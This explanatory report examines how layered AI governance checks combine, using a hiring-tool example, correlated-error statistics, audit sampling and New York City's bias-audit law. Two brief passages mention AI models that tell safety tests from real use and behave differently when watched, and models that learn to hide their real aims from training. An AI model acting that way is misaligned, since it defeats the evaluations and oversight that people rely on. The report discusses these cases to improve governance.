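# Combining human review, sampled audits, machine-readable records and automated checks in AI governance

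## The four kinds of check and why they are combined

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and company rules meant to keep AI systems safe, lawful and fair. Much of it consists of four kinds of check on what those systems do. In human review, a person examines an AI output, a decision or a document and can change or reject it. In a sampled audit, someone examines selected cases to judge the whole set. A machine-readable record is structured information about a system or its outputs that software can read, such as a log or an entry in a register. An automated check is a test that software runs without a person, ranging from a fixed rule to a judgement by another AI model. Lawmakers and standards bodies usually apply several of these checks to the same system, and each one is called a layer.

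### One hiring tool, four checks

Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 applications for shop jobs, half from women and half from men. It has bought software that scores each application by its similarity to those of past hires, then ranks the applicants. A recruiter invites 500 people from the top of the list. The software has an unintended fault. It takes points off for gaps in employment because few past hires had any. This lowers the ranking of people who stopped work to raise children, most of them women.

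The recruiter reads each application near the top before sending an invitation. A person can notice things nobody thought to program for, such as a foreign qualification under an unfamiliar name or a score that makes no sense, and can act on them at once. But the recruiter cannot see the pattern across 10,000 people, and never sees the applicants this fault has harmed, because they are ranked around 3,000th and nobody reads that far down. Human review is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international survey of the science, describes early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages this habit. Training may not solve the problem. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*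 (2025), a speaker named Givens pointed out that most people who use AI are not experts in it.

An auditor might draw 300 applications from the whole pool, including rejected applicants, and compare each score with the stated requirements of the job. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year employment gap, and see whether the score drops. That would expose both the fault and its cause. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, calls being able only to submit inputs and observe outputs the minimum access for an audit; access to source code, model parameters and training data can widen what an auditor finds. Even with that access, an auditor cannot detect some harms, because they appear only over a long period. A sample can also miss a rare fault, and an auditor whose brief covers only race may never test the effect of an employment gap.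 If the vendor updates the software a month later, the findings apply to a version that the retailer no longer uses.

The records here are a log and a model document. The log stores the time, the software version, the score and the recruiter's decision for every application. The model document describes the training data, the intended use and the known limits of the software. With a good log, an investigator can find out months later why an applicant got no interview, or whether the recruiter ever overruled the ranking. But records stop nothing unless a person or a program reads them, and they usually fail because they are out of date or incomplete. They also contain only what their designers chose to store. If the log has no field for employment gaps and the model document describes the training data only as "historical hiring data", a reader will learn nothing about the fault from either.

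The automated check compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets an interview. If the top 500 contains 300 men and 200 women, the rates are 6% and 4%, and the women's rate is 0.67 of the men's. Software can compute this every night over every application and raise an alarm if the ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.8. The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ, which might be because of the software or the experience of the people who applied. It also can't be computed for a group that the data do not identify. Disability is the obvious example. At the National Academies workshop, Givens responded to the view that disability discrimination is too hard to measure by saying that more robust methods would remedy this. The check has another weakness when a general-purpose AI model does the ranking. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists as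 a critical finding of that survey that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

The costs differ as much as the blind spots do. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen only to show the proportions.

| Check | Applications covered | Staff time for each | Staff time in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads the top of the list | 500 | 4 minutes | 33 hours |
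| Auditor examines a sample | 300 | 30 minutes | 150 hours |
| Log and model document | 10,000 | almost none | set-up and upkeep |
| Test of selection rates | 10,000 | almost none | set-up and upkeep |

An auditor who spent half an hour on each of 10,000 applications would need 5,000 hours, close to three years of one person's work. The selection-rate test covers all 10,000 applicants with almost no work and produces a single ratio.

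### Audit, evaluation and assurance

People use these three words loosely, but the differences matter when a company says that someone has checked its system. Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any measurement of what a system does. For example, the vendor's own engineers evaluate the ranking software when they test it on last year's applications.

The final draft of an international standard on managing AI (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the audit criteria are met. This definition allows for internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself or pays an outsider to carry out. Diakopoulos takes a stricter view, arguing that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it, and that "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a better word when a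 product team examines its own product.

Accountants use "assurance" in almost the opposite sense, to mean an independent party's statement of confidence, based on evidence, that somebody else's claim meets set criteria. This sense is more useful for AI governance because it has two levels. Suppose the retailer claims that during 2026 its software selected women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. An accounting firm giving limited assurance might interview staff, compare monthly totals and look for odd figures, then report that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the claim was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the firm would also trace a sample of figures back to the original applications, recompute the rates and test whether the log was complete. It would then state that the claim was correct in all material respects. Even reasonable assurance does not guarantee that the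 claim is correct, and neither level covers whether 80% was a sensible target.

### The case for layers

The simplest argument for combining the checks is that, as the table shows, no single check is both quick and thorough, so it makes sense to use the quick ones to decide where to apply the slow ones. When the selection-rate test flags women's applications, the auditor retrieves them from the log and spends the 150 hours there, where the problem probably is. The auditor runs the matched pairs and finds the penalty for employment gaps, and the recruiter reopens the files that the software ranked too low.

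A second argument for combining checks is that any one of them can fail. Engineers and computer security specialists use the term "defence in depth" for placing several safeguards one behind another, so that a lapse in one does not lead straight to harm. James Reason of the University of Manchester gave the idea its best-known image, the Swiss cheese model, in 1990. In the model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

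Reason's model also separates active failures, the unsafe acts that lead directly to an accident, from latent failures, which may lie dormant for months. At the retailer, a recruiter who accepts a bad ranking commits an active failure. The vendor created a latent failure a year earlier by leaving the make-up of the training data out of the model document. Critics object that people apply the model too broadly and with too little support from other models. The model describes how accidents happen but does not estimate how often they happen.

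The same reasoning now guides developers of general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the survey behind the findings above on automation bias and test-aware models. Its November 2025 update (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) described developers as adopting defence in depth "to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures", with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The latest full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, it includes a Swiss cheese diagram and describes how the layers fit together: developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs after release, and use provenance tags and watermarks to help review incidents. More than 100 experts wrote the edition, but it makes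 no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. It is therefore better evidence that developers layer their safeguards, and of why, than of what regulators should require.

### The main worry

Combining checks costs more than the staff time in the table, because any check that can raise an alarm can also raise a false one, which somebody has to investigate. For a small employer, the combination could cost more than the ranking software saves.

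Responsibility can also become unclear. The recruiter assumes that an auditor has tested the software, the auditor assumes that a recruiter reads every application with care, and the vendor has written in the model document that supervision is the customer's job. When something goes wrong, each can blame another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how this can happen in its *AI RMF Core* (2023). People in charge of one part of an AI system's life often lack full visibility or control over the other parts, and later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. An outside auditor faces the same difficulty. A company that deploys an AI product may rely on another developer's model, so, as Diakopoulos observes, the auditor may need both companies to grant access.

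False confidence is probably the most serious of these dangers, and it can arise with a small change to the example. If the top 500 contains 275 men and 225 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.82 and the test passes, although the software still takes points off for employment gaps. The recruiter has signed off every invitation, the auditor, whose brief covered race, has found nothing, and every field in the log is filled in. The retailer now has four clean results, which give a manager less reason to look further than having none would. Combining checks helps when they fail separately, but here all four miss the same problem because nobody in the company thought of employment gaps. The arithmetic that makes layers of checks look so effective holds only if they miss things independently.

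Routine makes this worse, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, because the questions in an established framework turn into checkboxes, until completing the process can matter almost as much as understanding its purpose. The publication sees a recent NIST draft on testing as an attempt to avoid this, because organisations that follow the draft have to state their objectives before choosing what to measure. ISO/IEC, which defines a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk, also notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

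### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Despite this worry, combining the checks has become standard practice. Two widely known voluntary documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001, call for it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. NIST has also published a crosswalk that matches items in the AI RMF to the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard.

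| Kind of check | What NIST asks for | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001, according to NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Defined and documented processes for human oversight | Processes for responsible design; technical documentation; information for users |
| Sampled audit | Regular assessment by independent assessors, or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system | Internal audit programme; risk and impact assessments |
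| Machine-readable record | An inventory of AI systems; documentation of test sets, metrics and tools | Documentation of resources; technical documentation |
| Automated check | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in production | Monitoring and measurement; event logs |

The fit with the four kinds of check is loose in places. NIST does not mention sampling, so an organisation decides for itself how many cases an assessor examines. NIST also does not require documentation to be machine-readable or monitoring to be automated. Human oversight is the weakest match, because the ISO/IEC parts in that row concern design and paperwork more than a person's power to overrule the system. NIST covers that power separately, asking organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that departs from its intended use.

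Both documents are still in their first versions. NIST released AI RMF 1.0 on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). The items in the table don't concern these topics. The current edition of ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. Europe has adopted it as a European standard, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, issued its version in August 2026.

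Regulators have begun to expect the same combination. OCC (2026), a framework for the examiners who supervise US national banks, has separate headings for human-in-the-loop controls, testing, documentation and internal audit. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where most readers would expect "artificial intelligence". Croxton explains in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that this relabelling came from President Trump. The EU's AI Act legally requires a similar mix for high-risk systems.

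It is easy to read too much into a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO (2023) describes it as a way to handle risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* explains that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the expertise that certifying bodies need, which should make the certificates more consistent. The retailer could still earn one honestly while its software kept deducting points for time spent raising children.

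## Misses, false alarms and sample sizes when layers combine

A check's miss rate is the share of real problems it fails to catch, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Adding a second check changes both rates, and the size of the change depends on whether the two checks tend to go wrong on the same cases.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose the retailer's software has scored 100 of the 10,000 applications wrongly. Two automated checks, A and B, each run on every application and miss 10% of the wrong scores. The retailer investigates anything that either check flags, so a wrong score goes undetected only when both miss it. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives a joint miss rate of 1%, or one of the 100 wrong scores.

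That multiplication assumes that B does as well on the cases A has missed as on all the others. To drop the assumption, write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates. For each wrong score, record a 1 for a check that misses it and a 0 for a check that catches it. The product of the two records is 1 only when both checks miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, p1·p2, plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. The covariance equals the correlation between the misses, φ, times the two standard deviations, and a record of 0s and 1s that averages p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

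joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

φ is 0 when the two checks miss cases independently, 1 when they miss exactly the same cases, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. If each check misses 10% of cases, the probability that both miss a given case is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Correlation of misses (φ) | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
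| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At φ = 0.4, more than four times as many wrong scores escape as the simple multiplication predicts. B still catches 90% of wrong scores overall, but only 54% of those that A has missed, which the retailer bought it to catch. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains the same problem in medical testing, where the second of two positively dependent tests catches a smaller share of the patients whom the first has missed. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the accuracy of each test also limits how strong the correlation can be. Two checks with different miss rates can't have a φ of 1, for example, because the worse one must miss some cases that the better one catches.

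Two checks can miss the same cases even if neither influences the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for software, which is that some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong scores are easy to spot and 20 are hard, and each check misses 0.5% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if the checks fail independently within each group, about 4.6% of all the wrong scores get past both checks, the same as with φ = 0.4, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

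Buying B from a different supplier may therefore achieve little. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same AI model. Using different evidence for each check matters more. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two diagnostic tests can reasonably be treated as independent only if they rely on different biology, as when one looks for visible tissue damage and the other is a PCR test. The retailer could come close to this by pairing a check that reads each application with one that alters a single detail and records whether the score changes.

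### False alarms add up

If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless applications, and the retailer investigates every application that either check flags, the combined false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. Of the 9,900 applications with correct scores, A alone would flag 495, and A and B together would flag about 965.

When the same harmless applications set off both checks, the retailer has fewer separate alarms to investigate. A φ of 0.4 between the false alarms brings the combined false-alarm rate down to 7.85%. This correlation need not equal the correlation between misses. Two checks work worst together when they tend to miss the same cases but raise false alarms on different ones.

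B's value depends on both. If everything is independent, B finds nine more wrong scores and raises 470 more false alarms, or about 52 for each wrong score. If the misses have a φ of 0.4 and the false alarms are still independent, B finds only about five more wrong scores, with 87 false alarms for each. Whether B is worth using depends on how bad a wrong score is and how long an investigation takes, and for a shop job it might not be.

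### Checks in parallel and checks in a chain

So far both checks have examined every case, which medical statisticians call parallel testing. Many organisations can't afford this when a person does one of the checks, so they use triage instead. A filter examines every case, people review only the cases it flags, and the organisation acts only if a reviewer agrees with the filter.

In a chain like this the catch rates multiply, because a problem gets a response only if the filter flags it and a reviewer then recognises it. If the filter catches 90% of the wrong scores and reviewers recognise 80% of those they see, the chain catches 72%. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that the filter and the reviewers err independently and each have a false alarm rate of 5%.

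| Arrangement | Applications people read | Wrong scores caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 90 | 495 |
| Filter and reviewers in parallel | 10,000 | 98 | 965 |
| Filter, then reviewers | 585 | 72 | 25 |

Adding human review to the filter reduced the number of problems caught from 90 to 72, because reviewers dismissed some correct alarms, but it also removed nearly all the false ones. A firm that describes its triage system as "automated screening plus human review" may give the impression that it catches 98% of problems, when the main benefit of its human review is to protect applicants and staff from the filter's mistakes.

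Positive correlation raises the catch rate of a chain. If the filter and the reviewers both do best on the obvious cases, the filter sends reviewers the cases they are good at, and with φ = 0.4 the chain catches about 77%. It cannot catch more than the filter's 90%. The 72% figure relies on independence, an assumption that *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes as common in medicine partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Manufacturers also typically don't report how their tests depend on one another, and buyers of AI filters may lack the same information.

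The people who run a chain can't see what its filter missed. At the retailer, reviewers read 585 applications and upheld 97 alarms, 72 of them correctly. Those figures would be the same whether the filter had let through ten wrong scores or a thousand, because nobody read the other 9,415 applications. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that when only some people in a study had the later test, estimates of accuracy are generally biased if the analysis ignores this. To learn what the filter missed, someone has to examine a sample of what it did not flag. Financial auditors follow the same logic under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed US companies. An auditor who samples only the bills a company recorded won't find the ones it left out of its accounts.

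### How large a sample has to be

If a share q of cases has a defect, a random sample of n cases will include at least one defective case with probability 1 − (1−q)^n. When 1% of cases have the defect, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

An auditor who finds no defects can use the same formula to estimate an upper limit on the true defect rate. Setting (1−q)^n equal to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read of an operation with no recorded complications. The rule works for samples of more than about 30. An auditor who finds no defects in 300 random cases can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but a 1% rate would still affect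 100 of the retailer's applicants.

Rare defects require much larger samples. An auditor needs to sample 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a defect that affects one case in 1,000. At half an hour each, as in the earlier example, reviewing them would take about 1,500 hours.

Finding the filter's misses therefore takes a large sample. The 9,415 unflagged applications contain ten wrong scores, a rate of about 0.1%, so a sample of 300 has only a 27% chance of including even one. A sample with no errors would still be consistent with a rate of up to 1%, or 94 wrong scores among the unflagged applications, which is more than the 90 that the filter caught. An auditor could truthfully report finding no errors in 300 unflagged cases even if the filter missed half of all wrong scores.

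These figures assume that a reviewer who reads a defective case recognises the defect. If reviewers recognise only a share s of defects, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1−sq)^n. With s at 80%, a clean sample of 300 puts the defect rate below about 1.25% instead of 1%, and finding the one-in-1,000 defect takes 3,744 cases instead of 2,995. An auditor can make up for that with a larger sample. But if reviewers don't know what to look for, s is close to zero and no practical sample is large enough. The PCAOB treats this as part of nonsampling risk and warns that an auditor who fails to recognise errors could examine every item and still miss them.

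Reviewers' false alarms, by contrast, inflate the measured defect rate. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of good cases will report about three defects in a clean sample of 300. When the true defect rate is one in 1,000, most reported defects will be false alarms, so someone has to re-examine them before anyone calculates a rate.

### Random and risk-based samples

An auditor who suspects where the errors are can find more of them by sampling there than by sampling at random from the whole pool. Say that 80 of the retailer's 100 wrong scores are among 1,000 applications with long employment gaps, and the other 20 are scattered over the remaining 9,000. A random sample of 300 from the whole pool would contain about three wrong scores, while a sample of 300 from the applications with gaps would contain about 24, enough to see a pattern and work out its cause.

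The risk-based sample shows an error rate of 8% when the rate for the whole pool is 1%, so nobody should quote its result as the system's error rate. It also can't find any of the 20 wrong scores elsewhere, which may come from a fault nobody has thought of. A random sample can select any case, including those nobody suspected.

Under *AS 2315*, financial auditors examine in full any items they consider too risky to sample, such as a single entry large enough to distort the accounts. They may divide the rest into groups of similar items and take a representative sample from each. At the retailer, an auditor with time for 300 applications might take 200 from those with gaps and 100 from the others, then scale each result up to the size of its group. The estimate for the whole pool would be right on average, but the estimate for the larger group would be imprecise, because finding no errors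 in 100 cases is consistent with an error rate of 3%, or 270 people.

### The accountants' audit risk model

An auditor's sample is usually one layer among several, because the organisation already has controls of its own. Accountants have a simple way of deciding how much work to do in that situation. Their audit risk model multiplies three probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

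Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. The product of the three is the chance that a serious error arises and gets past both the controls and the auditor.

Suppose the retailer's auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor puts inherent risk at 80%, because the software learned from past hires, and control risk at 50%, because the nightly test of selection rates and the recruiter might catch a fault. Dividing 5% by 80% × 50% gives an allowed detection risk of 12.5%. If the fault affects 1% of applications, a random sample of 207 applications would be enough. If the auditor did not rely on the retailer's controls at all, control risk would be 100%, the allowed detection risk would fall to 6.25%, and the sample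 would need 276 applications. *AS 2315* also says, without the arithmetic, that lower assessed risks allow the auditor a smaller sample.

The model depends on assumptions that suit invoices better than AI systems. An appendix to PCAOB's *AU Section 350*, an older version of the sampling standard, relates the risk in an auditor's sample to other sources of assurance. According to a footnote, the appendix treats nonsampling risk as negligible, which means it assumes that auditors recognise the errors they see. That is reasonable for checking whether an invoice matches a payment, but much less so for judging whether a ranking was fair.

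The 80% and the 50% are also judgements, and the auditor can rarely measure either. The PCAOB expects auditors to revise them if a sample contains more errors than they imply. A clean sample gives auditors no reason to revise them, even if they set control risk too low and therefore tested a smaller sample.

Multiplying the three figures is valid only if each takes account of the ones before it. Detection risk should be the auditor's chance of missing the errors that got past the controls. An auditor who takes it from a general sampling formula is assuming that those errors are no harder to spot than others. If the auditor's misses and the controls' misses have a correlation (φ) of only 0.2, the audit risk in the example is 7.6% instead of 5%. If the controls miss everything that the auditor misses, it is 10%.

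### Evidence on whether layers fail independently

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

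Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and 27 programs did. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

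Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight of the 27 programs failed at once on two cases. Programs from the two universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. Some were reasoning errors that intelligent people make independently. For instance, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but computer rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases.

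Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and originally concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification and obtained 48 acceptable programs from 23 models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the model or the language did not eliminate these shared failures. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points instead of finding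 the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, so voting almost eliminated the damage that one bad program could do. It did not help with cases that the programs commonly got wrong, because the majority was wrong too. A governance system with several layers can likewise be expected to compensate for one careless reviewer or one badly designed filter, but to be far weaker against problems that are hard for every layer.

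Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which more of the models had answered, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing an old AI check with a better one may therefore lower that check's miss rate but make its misses overlap more with those of the other AI checks.

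Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms use language models to rank the same applicants for similar jobs, and each firm interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated. When each firm picked a model at random, around 20% got none. This shows that an applicant whom one model ranks too low can't count on another firm's model to correct the mistake. The 20% is not a measure of error, though, because some overlap is reasonable when well-qualified applicants should do well everywhere.

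The agreement rates from Kim and colleagues describe which wrong answer two models give, but the formula for joint misses depends on how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for AI judges, which are models that grade or flag the outputs of AI systems. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two judges' errors was 0.39, close to the 0.4 in the worked example. A standard formula for the number of independent votes a panel is worth, n/(1 + (n−1)φ), gives 2.2 for the nine judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

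By the same measure, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between four and six votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do. Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, and the correlation could differ for checks on clearer questions. But the average φ was 0.44 on a separate task with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step on the original task made their errors more alike.

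Combining different kinds of check looks more promising. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI judges missed the same cases far more often than a fixed-rule check and an AI judge did.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show that the protection gained by combining safety training techniques depends on whether the techniques fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten times if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to hide its real aims. Three techniques that are easy to add to current practice shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training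 on another AI model's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two others complemented each other. Debate between models before a human judge could expose a deceptive model, while altering a model's internal representations would withstand several conditions that could defeat debate.

From this they argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. The formula for joint misses supports them. If the existing layer misses 10%, adding a layer that misses 20% independently leaves a joint miss rate of 2%, while adding one that misses 10% with a φ of 0.4 leaves 4.6%. But they call their comparison of techniques exploratory. It is based on reasoning about how each one works, not on measurements, and two techniques that share a weakness in theory might still fail on different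 occasions.

An organisation can measure the overlap between two of its layers if it has a set of cases with known problems. It runs both layers on the set, counts the problems that both miss, and compares the count with the number expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. With 200 known problems and two layers that each miss 10%, the expected number of joint misses is two if the layers are independent and about nine if φ is 0.4. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two cases apart. The method fails when the layers are very reliable. To show that two layers jointly miss fewer than one problem in a million, an organisation would need, by the rule of three, three million known problems with no joint misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that, at extremely low failure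 rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions of life-critical software fail independently.

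## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, regulates automated hiring and promotion tools. If the retailer in the earlier examples recruited in the city, the law would require only one of its four checks, the audit. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. The audit must be independent and less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of it.

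New York City began enforcing its bias audit requirement in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. In theory, the public and the city provide further checks, since job seekers can read the audit summary and complain, and DCWP can penalise the employer. But both have little information to act on when an employer publishes nothing.

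### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers employers and employment agencies that hire or promote people in the city, including for remote jobs that report to a New York office. It does not cover tool vendors, although most employers lease their tools from them. A tool counts if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test under DCWP's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported.

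Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that each employer applies this test itself. The retailer could argue that its recruiter gives work experience more weight than the software's score. The software would then fall outside the law, even though the recruiter never sees the people the software ranked around 3,000th. Another retailer using the same software might decide that the law requires an audit. Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge either decision.

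An employer that considers itself covered must tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It can do this in the job advertisement or by writing to applicants. The notice must also explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree.

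Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job advertisement. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad audit result may therefore decide that publishing it is riskier than breaking the law by withholding it.

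Job seekers cannot sue under Local Law 144, so enforcement has depended on complaints to DCWP. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors later concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The auditors' reading is more convincing, because DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources. If it had lacked the power to investigate, it would probably have cited that instead.

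### The impact ratio

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two.

US employers usually compare this number with the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination and that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

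Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then compares the shares of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a disparity near the top of the list. In the first example, the retailer invited 6% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the scores of both sexes follow bell curves of the same width, about 54% of the men and 46% of the women are above the median, so the same software passes the audit's test with a ratio of about 0.85.

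### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. It leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, though employers have long discriminated on all three. The ratio also doesn't show whether high scorers do the job well or how recruiters use the ranking.

An auditor may also combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose other employers contribute 9,000 applicants, half of them women, and the tool selects 40% of each sex. The retailer contributes 500 men and 500 women, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The retailer's own ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 0.96, and the retailer can publish the pooled one. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was included in its audit.

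If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports, and could not identify the type of data in another 9%. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Such an audit gives little or no information about how the tool treats real people.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. To see how much this can matter, suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not give their sex. If all 200 were women, the true selection rate for women would lie between these limits:

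360 ÷ (1,000 + 200) = 30% and (360 + 200) ÷ (1,000 + 200) = 47%

The ratio could therefore be anything from 0.75 to 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

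Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, this removed 20% of the impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues ran their study in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mainly of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates, and trained 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which produced two more audits.

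| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
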